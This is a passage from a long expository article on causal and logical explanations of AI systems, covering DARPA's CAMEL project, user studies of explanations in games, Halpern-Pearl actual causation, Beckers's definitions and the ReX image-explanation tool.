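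Marques-Silva credits that step to two teams working independently. Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche at the University of California, Los Angeles, published their account in 2018, and Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Marques-Silva followed in 2019. He says they aimed to provide a formal alternative to the mostly informal methods other researchers were developing at the time. So the growing interest in XAI did influence them, partly because they objected to those methods.

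The two strands differ in their relation to the programme. Darwiche's group appears to have been a partner in one of DARPA's development teams, so the 2018 work may not have been independent of the programme. The other strand developed mainly in Europe. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge French and European Union funding, and Marques-Silva says the European Research Council turned down his applications between 2012 and 2022. The council has since helped to fund the work of Bassan and colleagues, together with Israeli and German funders, and Boumazouza and colleagues had French public money and support from industry. Demand for explanations did revive after 2016, but most of the logic used to produce this kind of explanation had been in continuous use since the 1980s.

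## What did DARPA's own causal project build and find?

Logical explanations require proof, which restricts them to small networks or tiny changes in the input. The XAI programme's causal project, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), relied instead on experiments, which require less computation. Charles River Analytics ran it with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Brown University and Roth Cognitive Engineering. The company's project page, *CAMEL*, lists the four-year contract at close to $8 million, about the most that Gunning had told bidders to expect.

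According to Gunning and Aha, the team planned to add or remove concepts that users would recognise, record the effect on the system's output, fit a causal model to the results, and turn that model into a short narrative. The team tried this on a classifier that detects pedestrians, then on agents that play video games.

### Switching off concepts in an image classifier

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) described the first version in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They point out that a neural network is already a causal model of itself, with its units as the variables and its weights supplying the equations. But a user learns nothing from being told that a certain unit caused the network to detect a pedestrian. They wanted a smaller causal model whose variables were things like heads and feet. Ideally, it would give the same outputs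 as the network and respond the same way to changes in the input.

They built it in four steps.

1. **Compress.** An autoencoder is a small network that squeezes data into a compact code and then reconstructs the data from the code. The team inserted autoencoders at several depths in the classifier. Each one converted the activations there (the numbers that the units produce for a given picture) into a set of maps showing where in the picture some feature appears. These maps are the "concepts".
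2. **Experiment.** They ran the classifier on many pictures, blanking each concept at random with a probability of one in ten, and recorded the effect on everything further along. Blanking is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Because chance decides which concepts to blank, nothing in the picture can be a common cause of the blanking and the output.
3. **Fit.** They reduced each concept to its average over the picture, and then to "high" or "low". To these values they fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. They did not have to discover which way the arrows run, since the classifier computes in one direction.
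4. **Rank.** They asked the Bayesian network which concepts had the largest expected causal effect on the output.

The compression step determines what the concepts are. The team trained each autoencoder to preserve the activations and the classifier's final answer, and to avoid producing scattered or redundant maps. They penalised a changed answer far more heavily than changed activations, so an autoencoder could lose detail as long as the classification stayed the same. They adjusted the balance between these penalties by hand, in factors of ten, until the output "seemed reasonable".

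Harradon and colleagues altered a code and decoded it instead of blanking the original units. Units vary together, so changing one alone may create a combination that no picture could produce, which would make the experiment misleading. They expected decoding the altered code to keep the combinations realistic.

The ranking uses two formulas. Let X be a concept, y an output, Z everything observed about the case, and Z′ the part of Z that is not downstream of X. The effect of setting X to x is

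Effect(x → y, Z) = P(y | do(X = x), Z′) − P(y | Z′),

and the expected causal effect averages this over the values that X might have had in the case:

Σ_x P(X = x | Z) × Effect(x → y, Z).

Suppose a concept is high in half of all pictures and no earlier concept influences both it and the output. The classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.9 if we set the concept to high and 0.3 if we set it to low. Without intervention the probability is 0.6, so the two effects are +0.3 and −0.3. The concept is high in 75 per cent of the pictures that the classifier labels "pedestrian", so its expected effect for such a picture is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15.

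This measure compares an intervention with leaving the concept alone, not with removing it. If the concept were high in 99 per cent of pictures, setting it to high would raise the probability by only 0.006, but setting it to low would cut the probability to 0.3. A concept can therefore score low even when removing it would make the output much less likely.

Harradon and colleagues tried the method on birds and pedestrians. They trained VGG16, a widely used image classifier design, to detect pedestrians, and its top concept had an expected effect of 0.175 across the dataset. A concept that seemed to mark a person's outline scored 0.097, and one that seemed to mark feet scored 0.0007. They suggested that visible feet may matter little to the classification. They chose the labels "outline" and "feet" themselves, by looking at pictures with similar maps. The experiments support the claim that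 an internal pattern affects the output, but the claim about feet also depends on whether they labelled the pattern correctly.

Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, tested CAMEL's explanations on 22 people doing a pedestrian classification task. The explanations increased participants' trust in the system and their willingness to accept it, but did not help them predict what it would do. DARPA wanted users to trust a system when they should, and people who trust it more without being able to predict it may be worse off.

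### The agent that had memorised its moves

For its work on autonomous systems, the team needed an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. After a week of playing and rating 1980s video games, the researchers chose Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The player scores by travelling along new segments of a grid and dies on touching any of five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action so that the agent can choose the best one.

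The agent played well. It would approach an enemy and turn into a side street at the last moment, apparently on purpose. The team hoped to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy, and would have carried straight on had the enemy not been there." Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recount in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that they could not get sensible explanations out of their software. When they altered the situation, the agent's choices followed no consistent pattern. They spent a lot of time debugging the software before they suspected that the problem was the agent.

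The researchers at Massachusetts and Brown then built a copy of Amidar in which they could change one thing at a time. In tests reported in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), they removed one to four enemies, shifted an enemy along its path, added a segment to the grid, marked some segments as already visited, or started the player somewhere else. Marking a single segment as visited brings the level slightly closer to completion, yet in one example it cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. After changes to the visited segments or the starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without completing a segment.

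The altered games were not too hard to play. An agent trained with random starting positions earned 90 per cent of the original agent's normal reward, and one trained with some segments already visited earned 77 per cent. Opening each training game with 50 random moves nearly doubled the reward in the altered games. Training longer raised the agent's normal score but made it slightly worse at coping with changes.

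Druce and colleagues compare the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what he would have done in a different scene. They call its actions "fundamentally unexplainable", which is too strong if taken literally, because anyone can alter the board, rerun the network and obtain a true counterfactual about its next move. Although the agent's moves had causes in the model at the level of pixels, the counterfactuals revealed no simple causal pattern in the terms a player would use, such as a rule about enemies or unvisited segments.

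The team next asked whether other learning algorithms would produce agents that behaved more consistently. In every environment, agents did well in the conditions they had trained in and poorly when the conditions changed, though some did better than others. One of the environments was CoinRun, a game that can generate many different levels. After training on 10,000 variants, an agent using PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, coped with 90 per cent of new variants, while one using DQN coped with 80 per cent.

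The researchers also used CartPole, in which the agent must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, and varied the starting position much more in the tests than in training. PPO kept the pole up for 500 steps in 92 per cent of tests and DQN in 82 per cent. The team also tested DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict its environment and plans ahead. It did best in runs of up to 50 steps, but ranked between PPO and DQN over 500. The team had limited its predictions to 50 steps to save computing time, and lacked the resources to run it on the more complex games. An agent probably has to cope with new conditions if its choices are to follow rules that people can state, but coping with them doesn't show that its choices follow such rules.

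For the Amidar agent itself, the team stopped trying to explain individual moves and tried to show users when to trust the agent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes an interface that plotted the error in the agent's reward estimates against how far the current situation was from the nearest one in training. "What if" panels showed whether the agent would keep at least three quarters of its usual score if, for example, the player started elsewhere.

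They tested it on 18 people. On a five-point scale, acceptance averaged 4.02 with the explanations and 2.67 without, a statistically significant difference. Trust averaged 3.32 with the explanations and 2.6 without, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058), although the abstract describes both increases as significant. Participants became only slightly better at predicting how well the agents would perform. The group with explanations also trained for about 15 minutes, while the other group trained for less than five. The trust questionnaire mixed confidence in the agent with confidence in one's own ability to judge it, so it is hard to know whether a higher score is desirable for an agent this brittle.

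### Planted faults in StarCraft II

CAMEL's last and most successful study used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. On the team's custom map, a player defends a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three attackers, and may hand one group to an AI agent. Points depend on how many marines survive and how much damage the supply depot takes. Players received explanations in a review after the fighting, because the explanations would have been too much to absorb during it.

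The first attempt failed because the scenario needed an agent with sophisticated tactics, and users without a background in AI had only about an hour to learn how it behaved. For the final study, the team "poisoned" its agents so that they would fail in particular situations. One agent stopped shooting and walked towards the attackers when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The agents performed poorly in about a third of the waves.

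Because the researchers had planted the faults, they knew the correct explanation and could check whether participants had learned it. Planting the faults also made the agents much easier to explain than the one in Amidar, since the faults followed a short rule about things players could see.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, an entry in the programme's XAITK software toolkit, describes the causal model. Its variables are quantities such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. The team fitted the model to several hundred episodes of play, and it predicted the agent's actions in other episodes with over 99 per cent accuracy. To explain an action, the software searches for values of these variables that would have changed it. It might report that the agent would have moved to a certain location if there had been more than two enemies in the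 top half.

The accuracy figure is evidence at the level Pearl calls association. It shows that the model could predict actions in episodes like those it was fitted to, but the explanations are about what the agent would do in altered situations. A direct test would alter the game and check whether the agent did what the explanation predicted. The team had exposed the Amidar agent's weaknesses this way.

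The study compared how participants played alone, with the AI before any explanation, and with the AI after explanations. Druce and colleagues report that the explanations improved participants' scores and their understanding of the agent, and that they found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Participants became better at choosing when to use the AI. Some also worked around its faults, for example by using their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter.

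This is the best evidence that CAMEL worked, but outsiders cannot properly assess it. Druce and colleagues say that the full findings appear elsewhere, but no public report giving the sample size or effect sizes could be found. Charles River says on its page that the study supported all the main hypotheses, but gives no figures. If the same people went through the three conditions in order, as the description suggests, practice may account for some of the improvement. *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) presents the playable system.

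The researchers were struck by how badly participants misunderstood the agents and how firmly they held to their first impressions. Participants had 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II and expected the AI to behave like the opponents in commercial games. After a few failures, some called it terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human player would fail for that reason. One participant thought an agent was going after "the biggest guy" when it was attacking the nearest enemy. The team had more success after it asked people to read each explanation aloud, say what it meant, and compare clear examples of good and bad play.

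The Navy has since given Charles River Analytics $3 million for EXTRA, a project to explain reinforcement-learning agents in simulations of naval and marine operations.

### The gardener and the Queen

The CAMEL team did not solve the problem of choosing which counterfactuals to show a user, and even a perfect causal model would not have solved it. Many different changes to a situation would usually have led the agent to act differently. A large change to one variable might be enough, or small changes to several, and one change can strengthen or cancel another. Every change or combination that would have altered the action gives a true counterfactual, but a user has time for only one or two.

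The lender that scores applicants on income plus twice savings has the same problem on a small scale. The applicant it refused would have got the loan with 10 more in income, 5 more in savings, or 4 more in income and 3 more in savings. All three statements are true, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one.

Druce and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example from philosophy. Some flowers die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. People blame the gardener and would think it absurd to mention the Queen. But a causal model of the flowers treats the two alike, since water from either would have had the same effect. People distinguish them because watering the flowers was the gardener's job, which is a fact about what people expect rather than how flowers grow.

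A simple fix is to rank the possible changes and show the user the top few, but someone has to choose how to rank them. The smallest change may be impossible, and the most likely change may be one the user already knows about. Druce and colleagues considered automatic ranking an open research problem. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal criteria for selecting causes, some of which depend partly on what is normal.

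### A causal model of the game

Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working outside the programme with Australian funding, also developed causal explanations for a StarCraft II agent and published their results in full. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) began by drawing a causal diagram by hand. It has nine variables, such as the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units, and each arrow belongs to one of four actions. While the agent trained, they used regression to estimate how strongly each action affected each variable.

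When a user asks "why?", their system follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports only the start and end of the chain. This is one answer to the problem of selection, based on psychological research showing that people explain actions mainly by their goals. When a user asks "why not?", the system compares the chain for the action taken with the chain for the alternative. In one example, the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, and the explanation was that having more supply depots was more desirable because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

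Madumal and colleagues divided 120 online participants evenly among four conditions: no explanation, an existing method that names relevant variables, their causal explanations, and a more detailed version of those explanations. Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask questions about each. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, earning two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know".

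| Condition | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. People given causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the relevant variables (p = 0.034). Those given the detailed version did not score significantly higher than either group, so adding causal detail brought no measurable benefit. Trust did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a further study with 90 participants, in which explanations that refer to later actions also did better than two baselines.

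CAMEL's early studies found the reverse pattern, in which trust or acceptance rose but prediction hardly improved. Trust and understanding evidently need to be measured separately.

The Melbourne diagram also differs from CAMEL's models because it represents how actions change the game, not what happens inside the agent's network. The explanations assume that the agent acts to obtain the rewards at the end of the chain. If the agent had memorised its moves, as the Amidar agent had, the system could still have generated the explanation that the agent built a supply depot to destroy more enemies.

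Madumal and colleagues checked how well their models predicted agents' actions. With linear regression, accuracy was 94.7 per cent in StarCraft II but ranged from 57 to 84 per cent in five simpler environments. The high accuracy in StarCraft II makes the assumption about goals more plausible there, but it doesn't establish that the network computes anything like the chain in the diagram.

### What the whole programme produced

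CAMEL was one of eleven development teams. Another, at the University of California, Los Angeles, aimed to extract causal diagrams from its system's representation of a scene and use them to predict the results of other actions. Most teams relied on other techniques, including heat maps, text explanations, and examples from the training data.

About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them in person or by video, and the rest completed the studies by themselves, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. DARPA originally planned to give every team one of two common problems in the second phase, but dropped the plan because it came to think that a variety of problems would be more valuable. Evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory instead scored how well each team had designed its study. As a result, the programme produced many experiments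 but no common test of whether causal explanations worked better than heat maps.

The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was to summarise theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model, and check the model against the teams' results. The programme's managers later described the computational model as "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. Gunning and Aha show an early one, in which an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, which in turn affects performance and trust. This model guided what the studies measured, but it could not calculate which explanation would help a given user.

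When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, since a doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They thought that user studies were still the best test of an explanation and that measures of effectiveness needed much more work. They also reported some evidence that training a system to produce explanations can improve its accuracy, because the explanations give it more to learn from. This counts against a strict version of the trade-off DARPA had assumed in 2016. They also highlighted work at Berkeley in which letting users give the system advice raised trust more than explanations alone did, which bears on Gunning's last question, about correcting errors.

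### Do explanations improve decisions?

Research on people working with AI has grown quickly since then, and there are now enough experiments to pool. The largest and newest analysis is in *AutoAnalysis*, where Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

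Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory because studies with and without explanations may differ in other ways. Explanations could also raise scores without helping people understand the AI's advice. People gained most where the AI alone outperformed them, and in such tasks anything that persuades them to follow its advice will help. The same persuasion would do harm when the AI is wrong.

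The harder test is whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, published in 2024 and covering 74 studies of mostly older systems, found no sign that they did. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, separating them by whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. The combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when participants got explanations without this feedback, and 0.30 better when they got both.

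Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when the AI is reliable, and that they can then connect what they learn to the explanations. This would fit CAMEL's results in StarCraft II, where players received points at the end of every wave and could compare the explanations with what happened. But the favourable estimate is based on only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none of them compared people who received it with people who did not.

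## When does an input count as a cause of the output?

Suppose some flowers die for lack of water. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, and also if the Queen had. We need a definition of cause to decide whether both failures to water the flowers caused their death, and a definition of explanation to decide which of them explains it. The most influential definitions come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They defined actual causes in 2001 and revised the definition in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the 2015 version, known as the modified definition, to neural networks.

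### Actual causes

Lawyers use a but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives the example of a firm that hires a candidate only if neither of two reviewers objects. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. Suppose Billy rejects a religious candidate. If the candidate had not been religious, Cindy would have rejected him, so his religion fails the but-for test even though it is plainly why he did not get the job.

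Halpern's remedy is to repeat the test while holding some other facts as they actually were. Cindy did not object to this candidate. If we keep that fact fixed and make him non-religious, nobody objects and the firm hires him, so his religion is a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) summarizes the idea by calling A a cause of B if A passes the but-for test given some suitable condition C.

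The formal definition uses a structural causal model M and a context u, which gives the values of the outside factors and so fixes what actually happened. Let φ be the outcome and X one or more variables with actual values x. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the context u.
- **AC2.** There are different values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ would be false if we set X to x′ and held W at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
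- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true in that model and context. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

We can apply this to the applicant who has a job (x1), savings (x2) and a guarantor (x3), and to the lender that requires a job and either savings or a guarantor, x1 AND (x2 OR x3). Suppose first that the features do not affect one another. Holding some of them fixed then makes no difference, so the causes are the minimal sets of features whose loss would lead to a refusal: her job, and her savings and guarantor together.

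These are the contrastive explanations {1} and {2,3} again. Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* that contrastive explanations and actual causes coincide whenever the inputs are independent. Halpern suggested calling every member of a joint cause a cause too, so her savings and her guarantor each count, though for less than her job. A common measure of a cause's strength is its degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of variables we have to change or hold fixed. Her job scores 1 and her savings score 1/2. According to *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026), we can compute such scores for a black-box classifier from its inputs and outputs alone.

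Now suppose that the guarantor will sign only for someone with savings, so that x3 = x2. Taking away her savings takes away her guarantor too, and the lender refuses her, so her savings are a cause by themselves. Her guarantor is no longer a cause at all. If only the guarantor is removed, she still has her savings and the lender still accepts her. The pair is not minimal, because changing her savings is enough to change the decision.

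The lender's software is the same in both versions. The equation x3 = x2 describes how guarantors behave, so including it makes the question about a cause in the world as well as causes in the model.

### From causes to explanations

The Queen's failure to water the flowers is an actual cause of their death, just as the gardener's is. To exclude her failure, we have to consider what the listener already knows. Halpern therefore defined an explanation relative to a set K of the situations, or contexts, that the listener considers possible.

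His definition builds on the idea of a sufficient cause. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ if both are true (SC1), at least one member of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ (SC2), setting X to x would bring about φ in every context (SC3), and X has no superfluous members (SC4). Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with three arsonists in a dry forest and three contexts:

- in u₁, one match is enough to burn the forest down, and arsonists 1 and 2 each drop one
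- in u₂, one match is enough, and all three drop one
- in u₃, the fire needs two matches, and arsonists 1 and 3 each drop one.

They conclude that the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 are together a sufficient cause of the fire in u₁ and u₂. In u₁ the two matches are jointly an actual cause, since the forest survives only if we remove both. In u₂ all three matches together are the actual cause, and these two are part of it. In u₃ arsonist 2 dropped no match, so SC1 fails.

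In the example, arsonist 1 drops a match in all three contexts and the forest burns in all three, so his match meets the conditions by itself and the pair is not minimal. Adding a fourth context, u₄, in which the fire needs two matches and nobody drops any, makes the pair minimal, because one match would not start a fire there but two would.

X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K under the following conditions.

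- **EX1.** In every context in K where X = x and φ are true, some member of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ. Also, in every context in K, setting X to x would bring about φ.
- **EX2.** X is minimal.
- **EX3.** X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

"Arsonist 1 dropped a match" explains the fire to someone who knows that one match is enough and so considers only u₁ and u₂ possible. For someone who considers all four contexts possible, the explanation must also mention arsonist 2.

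This definition can also rule out the Queen's failure to water the flowers as an explanation. Suppose we take it for granted that she does not water other people's flowers, but don't know whether the gardener did. "The gardener didn't water them" guarantees dead flowers in every context we consider possible, so it is an explanation. "The Queen didn't water them" is not, because the gardener watered them in some of those contexts. But we get this result only if K excludes every context in which the Queen waters the flowers, and the definition doesn't specify which contexts to exclude.

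If K contains every possible applicant and the features are independent, the explanations of the loan approval are {job, savings} and {job, guarantor}, the same as the abductive explanations. If we already know that the applicant has a job, the explanations are {savings} and {guarantor}.

### When the necessity clause comes free

The first half of EX1, like SC2, is a necessity clause: it requires part of the explanation to belong to an actual cause. Checking it means searching for actual causes, which can take a lot of computation. Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1 gives conditions under which anything that meets SC1, SC3 and SC4 must meet SC2 as well:

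- the inputs do not affect one another
- every combination of input values occurs in some context
- the inputs include everything that directly affects the output
- at least one combination of inputs would give a different output.

The proof starts with a combination of feature values that gives a different output and changes as few of the actual values as possible. The changed features must include a member of the sufficient set, because leaving that whole set unchanged would guarantee the original output. They are also an actual cause, because no smaller change would alter the output. This is essentially the argument behind the duality of abductive and contrastive explanations.

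The example of the guarantor who copies the applicant's savings violates the first condition. Suppose that everyone in K has a job. Having a guarantor then ensures approval, so it passes the sufficiency test, but it fails the necessity clause because it is not part of any actual cause. Chockler and Halpern's own counterexample has the same structure.

The wording of the clause also affects which explanations count. Halpern required some subset of the explanation to be part of an actual cause, but Mothilal and colleagues, who applied his ideas to AI systems in 2021, required the subset to be a complete actual cause. Chockler and Halpern object to this using the example of an election in which any one of three votes is enough to win. Voter A's vote guarantees victory, but if B and C also vote for the candidate, only the three votes together are an actual cause. Under the stricter clause, the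 only explanation of the victory is therefore that all three voted for the candidate. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might be enough for a network to recognise it, and so might its tail and hind paws, but the stricter clause would accept only an explanation that combined both sets of features.

### Can people act on the explanation?

Beckers judges explanations by whether they reliably guide action. He imagines a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal an initial deposit plus 0.3 times income, and people with savings of over a million take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a program that learns from the bank's records may treat having a box as sufficient for a loan, even though taking out a box would not help anybody get one.

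Other explanations are misleading in less obvious ways. For example, an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 produce savings of 40,000, which is enough for a loan. An applicant who is told that her income and deposit are sufficient may spend 20,000 of her savings, and the bank will then refuse her. Beckers therefore includes in a sufficient explanation both the values that guarantee the output and the variables that nobody may interfere with if the guarantee is to hold. In this example, those variables would include her savings. An abductive explanation doesn't need to list such variables, because its guarantee holds whatever values the other features have.

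His counterfactual explanations add a contrast between the actual values and alternative values that would guarantee a different output. They also specify what must stay the same in both cases. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. An income just above 85,000 would have been enough if the applicant's savings had grown with it. If savings had stayed at 25,000, the applicant would have needed an income of just over 100,000. This condition on savings matters to anyone seeking recourse, meaning actions that would lead to a different decision.

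Beckers places actual causes between the two. He counts a fact as an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation and replacing it with some alternative would make the explanation worse. Suppose a fire sets off an office's sprinklers, which put it out. The fire guarantees that the building survives as long as nobody tampers with the sprinklers. But the absence of a fire would guarantee this whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire is not a cause of the building's survival. This is the right result for someone deciding how to protect a building, because lighting a fire would not help.

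Halpern's definition gives the same result as Beckers's for the fire, but a different one for the guarantor who copies the applicant's savings. The guarantor is a cause of the approval under Beckers's definition but not under Halpern's. Beckers's definition counts it as a cause because having a job and a guarantor ensures approval whatever the savings are, while having a job without a guarantor does not.

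*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) discusses another example with the same structure, from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one of the shots would have been fatal. Under Halpern's definition, only the leader caused the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result", but report that Halpern accepted it.

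Beckers's answer seems better for a jury, but less clearly so for the applicant, even by his own test. If she is told that her guarantor was a cause of the approval and concludes that she can spend her savings, the guarantor will withdraw and the lender will refuse her.

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of actual causation. Beckers constructs twelve in a 2021 paper alone, one of them equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition. He doubts that testing definitions on examples can decide between them, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. A sceptic could conclude that what counts as a cause of an AI system's output depends only on which definition the researcher prefers.

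The rival definitions diverge mainly when one input affects another, so the disagreement matters much less for explanations of the software alone. Beckers proved in 2022 that if the inputs do not affect one another, his notions of sufficiency are all equivalent, and so are his notions of causation. Halpern's definition then picks out the same features, if parts of causes count as causes. This follows from the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations, because every feature in an explanation of one kind also appears in some explanation of the other.

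### What happens when inputs affect one another

Inputs often affect one another in data about people. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) measured how much this changes the list of causes. The program it describes takes a neural network and a causal model of its inputs, and finds every actual cause of an output under Halpern's definition. It groups many choices of W together, calculates bounds on the network's output for the whole group, and discards the group if the bounds show that the output cannot change. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the group and tries again.

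Their case study used data from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income Americans buy food. They trained a network to flag households whose benefits might be wrong, and based the causal model on the programme's regulations. The median number of causes for a flagged household was 23. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median rose to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious. On artificial data, they recovered only a third of the true causes when they assumed independence. Most of the causes reported this way did change the output but included unnecessary features.

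Strobel and colleagues call a cause spurious if it conflicts with a causal model they built themselves, so the 14.9 per cent is only as reliable as that model. Even the correct list of 23 causes is too long for most people to use. The method also handles only yes-or-no features. It finished every test with up to 28 features within three minutes each, but none with 34. With ten features, it took about as long on a network with 96 hidden units as on one with 8,160, which is less surprising given that ten yes-or-no features allow only 1,024 inputs.

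### How ReX explains an image

A photograph has far too many pixels for an exact search. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents ReX, a tool that approximates causal explanations by covering up parts of the picture. In its causal model, each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if masked, for example with black. The output variable is 1 if the network still gives its original label. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep that label when all the others are masked.

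ReX needs no access to the inside of the network. It works as follows.

1. Divide the picture at random into four rectangles, and run the network on every combination of visible and masked rectangles.
2. Score each rectangle by its responsibility. A rectangle that secures the label alone scores 1, and one that needs a single partner scores 1/2.
3. Divide the most responsible rectangles into four again, and repeat until they contain fewer than ten pixels or all four score the same.
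4. Start again from other random divisions, 20 in all, and average the scores to obtain a map of responsibility.
5. Starting from a fully masked picture, reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the network gives the original label.

The revealed pixels are enough to produce the label, though a few may be unnecessary. Step 3 assumes that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. This isn't guaranteed, but it usually seems to be true in ordinary photographs.

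Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other methods on three networks and four collections of images. They applied step 5 to each method's ranking of pixels and measured how much of the picture that step had to reveal. ReX's ranking required revealing the least in every test. With ResNet50, a widely used network, its explanations covered 3 to 4 per cent of the picture on average, and the whole process took about six seconds. With a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network, they covered 14 to 22 per cent.

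Explanation size is a natural measure for a tool that looks for minimal sets, but it favours ReX and doesn't show whether the pixels belong to the right object. The evidence on that is mixed. On one collection of pictures, 64 per cent of ReX's average explanation for ResNet50 fell inside outlines people had drawn around the objects, about twice the figure for the next-best method. On another, ReX scored 62 per cent and two other methods did slightly better. When the researchers pasted patches over parts of pictures, 97 per cent of ReX's average explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the other methods.

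An image's classification can have several explanations. ReX found four separate ones for a photograph of a starfish. It also found that the rear tyre alone was enough to classify a partly hidden bus.

Chockler and colleagues prove that ReX's explanations are actual causes, but the proof concerns a fully masked picture, where the masking of the explanation's pixels is an actual cause of the network's failure to label it "bus". ReX therefore finds pixels that would produce the label if they were revealed in a blank picture. These may differ from the pixels that would have to be covered in the original picture to remove the label. For example, if the rear tyre and the front of the bus are each enough for the label, covering only the tyre will not change it.

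### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to cover necessity as well as sufficiency. They call a set of pixels necessary if masking it in the original picture changes the label. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. They also account for the network's confidence, since a sufficient set may produce the right label by only a small margin.

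In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with confidence 0.6. The sufficient pixels alone gave the same label with confidence 0.04. The complete explanation raised the confidence to 0.76, and the network labelled the rest of the picture "toilet seat". To reproduce the original confidence, Kelly and Chockler had to reveal 82 per cent of the picture, including pixels that lowered it. Across three networks, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4 per cent of the picture on average, while explanations that matched the original confidence covered about 53 per cent.

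In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ReX found a small set of pixels in a photograph of a ladybird that was enough for the label "ladybug" when all the other pixels were black. When they revealed at most 20 more pixels from the photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again. A set of pixels can therefore be sufficient when everything else is black but insufficient when a little more of the photograph is visible, which cannot happen with an abductive explanation.

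### Are masked pictures a fair test?

Masking can produce images unlike anything in the network's training data, such as the newt photograph with 96 per cent of its pixels blacked out. The network's response to such an image may show little about how the network handles ordinary photographs. Harradon and colleagues had a similar concern about blanking single units in CAMEL, and used autoencoders to avoid the problem.

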